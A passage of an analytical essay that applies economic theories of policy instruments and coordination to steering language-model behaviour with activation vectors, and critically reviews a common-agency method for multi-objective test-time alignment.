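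If one player has enough independent instruments for all its targets and the others don't, that player can hit its targets whatever the others do. Economists call the other players' policies neutral, meaning that they have no effect on the shared targets. Suppose the developer controls both vectors and wants ten more points of warmth and no change in sycophancy. The operator adds "be warm", which by itself would add 12 points of warmth and 8 of sycophancy. The developer solves again and moves the vectors from 1.5 and −1 to 0.37 and −1.13, which returns warmth and sycophancy to their levels before the instruction. The instruction may still change reply length or anything else the developer isn't targeting.

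If two players each have enough instruments but want different values for the same target, there is no equilibrium. Warmth, for example, cannot be both 10 and 15 points higher, so each player keeps undoing the other's last change. Acocella and colleagues note that this changes if using an instrument carries a penalty, because no player then fully controls the outcome. But even a small penalty can lead to a very wasteful compromise.

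Suppose the developer wants to raise warmth by 10 points and the operator wants to raise it by 15. Each has a vector that adds 10 points per unit of strength, and each minimizes its squared miss plus its squared strength. The developer settles at a strength of about −24 and the operator at about +26, which raises warmth by 12.4 points. One vector at a strength of 1.24 would have had the same effect. With real vectors, the text would break down long before reaching those strengths, so the outcome would depend on which of the two has the larger usable range.

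Players who agree on a target can still miss it. If both want warmth to rise by ten points, any pair of strengths that adds up to 1 will work, but the players have no rule for choosing a pair. If each supplies the full amount, warmth rises by 20. Acocella and colleagues call this a coordination failure. *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets* (Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett, 2005) extends the results to players who act repeatedly over time. If the players want different values and one of them has enough instruments, either the others cannot affect the targets they share with that player or no equilibrium exists.

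Applying this to a language model assumes that the players can respond to one another. A developer who fixes the vectors before release can't respond to a system prompt written afterward, so the advantage goes to whoever acts last, usually the user. A closed-loop controller lets the developer act last, because it measures the activations after the user has written and pushes them back to the developer's chosen reading. An operator's request for more warmth could then fail for no visible reason, though it would probably still have some effect because readings only partly determine behavior.

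When the players together have more instruments than targets, a central planner can fix the surplus instruments, but separate players have no equilibrium. One remedy is for some player to give up an instrument. For example, a developer could control only sycophancy and leave warmth to the operator, so that the two no longer try to set the same behavior to different levels. This works as long as each instrument suits its target by Mundell's ratio.

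### Objectives as rival principals

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds the conflict between objectives into the model's choice of words. It borrows the economic theory of common agency, in which several principals, such as rival clients, pay one agent to act in their interest. Each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, is a principal, and the language model is the agent.

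For each candidate next token, a reward model gives objective j a score qʲ, and the user gives the objective a weight wʲ. The principal then offers a reward yʲ between 0 and wʲqʲ. If Y is the sum of the offers and π₀ is the model's ordinary probability for the token, the new probability is proportional to

π₀ exp(Y/τ)

where a larger τ keeps the model closer to its ordinary behavior. Each principal wants the model to choose tokens that it values but also wants to offer little, so its payoff for a token is wʲqʲ − yʲ, averaged over the new probabilities. The algorithm finds the best offer for each principal while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the offers stop changing.

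This is Mundell's procedure of separate adjustments, and it raises his question of whether the adjustments converge. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium probabilities are unique. In their theorem about the algorithm, however, they assume that it converges and show that the result then satisfies the first-order conditions for an equilibrium. The algorithm can also report that it found no equilibrium.

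They present the method as an alternative to a weighted sum of the objectives, but another of their theorems shows that the equilibrium maximizes such a sum, minus two penalties for departing from the model's ordinary behavior. With J objectives, the main penalty is J times as large as it would be if the principals offered their full scores. That makes sense, because each principal relies partly on the others to persuade the model. The method therefore seems closer to a cautious weighted sum than to a different way of settling conflicts.

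The researchers tested the method with helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca 7B, an old and weak model, using 1,000 test prompts. They varied the weights and measured the area of outcomes that the resulting frontier beats. The method scored 261, and the best of three other methods scored 114. The paper reports an improvement of more than 200%, but the actual improvement is 129%. The same reward models supplied the method's initial rewards and graded the final replies, which probably raised its score. In a fairer comparison, a variant that used the same type of reward model as one of the other methods scored 177, while that other method scored 103.

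The advantage almost disappeared when humor was added as a third objective on Llama 2 7B Chat. The score rose from 7.17 to 7.26 over 31 sets of weights, and the gains were mostly in pairs that included helpfulness. The method also accepts weights, not desired values, so a developer with an exact target, such as keeping sycophancy where it is, would have to search for the weights that achieve it.

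### The IMF's Integrated Policy Framework

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which advises its member countries on economic policy, introduced its Integrated Policy Framework in 2020 to help governments choose several instruments jointly. It covers four instruments: the interest rate, buying and selling foreign currency, restrictions on capital flows, and rules that limit risky lending by banks. Older advice tended to assign each instrument its own target, much as Mundell did. Governments using the framework consider the instruments' effects together, because an instrument meant for one problem can ease or worsen another.

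Its main conclusion is that the best combination depends on the country and on what has gone wrong. If foreign investors suddenly withdraw their money and the currency falls, a country with a large currency market and little foreign debt can usually let it fall and use the interest rate for inflation and employment. In a country where companies owe a lot in dollars, the same fall could bankrupt many of them. Selling foreign currency reserves may then limit the damage, and the central bank doesn't have to raise interest rates in a recession to support the currency.

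For steering, the most useful feature is that the response depends on the cause of the problem. A therapy assistant may sound too agreeable because it is comforting an upset patient, or because the patient has stated a false belief with great confidence. The same vectors may have different effects in the two situations, so the developer could measure a separate effect matrix for each and switch between the solutions. This would require more test conversations and a classifier that can tell the situations apart.

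The framework also includes preventive instruments, such as limits on risky borrowing, which work best before a crisis and reduce the need for emergency measures later. Retraining a model on mixed-tone examples could serve the same purpose in steering, because it may weaken the link between warmth and sycophancy before anyone adds a steering vector.

Having four instruments for a few targets is consistent with Brainard's argument for using several instruments when their effects are uncertain, but each instrument has its own side effects. The IMF warns, for instance, that intervention should not replace adjustments an economy needs anyway. A developer could make a similar mistake by using ever stronger steering vectors to hide a flaw in the training data.

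The economic judgment behind the framework applies less well to steering. The IMF has to rely on theory and a limited number of past crises, but a developer can test combinations of settings directly and should trust the results over any general rule about which instrument suits which target.
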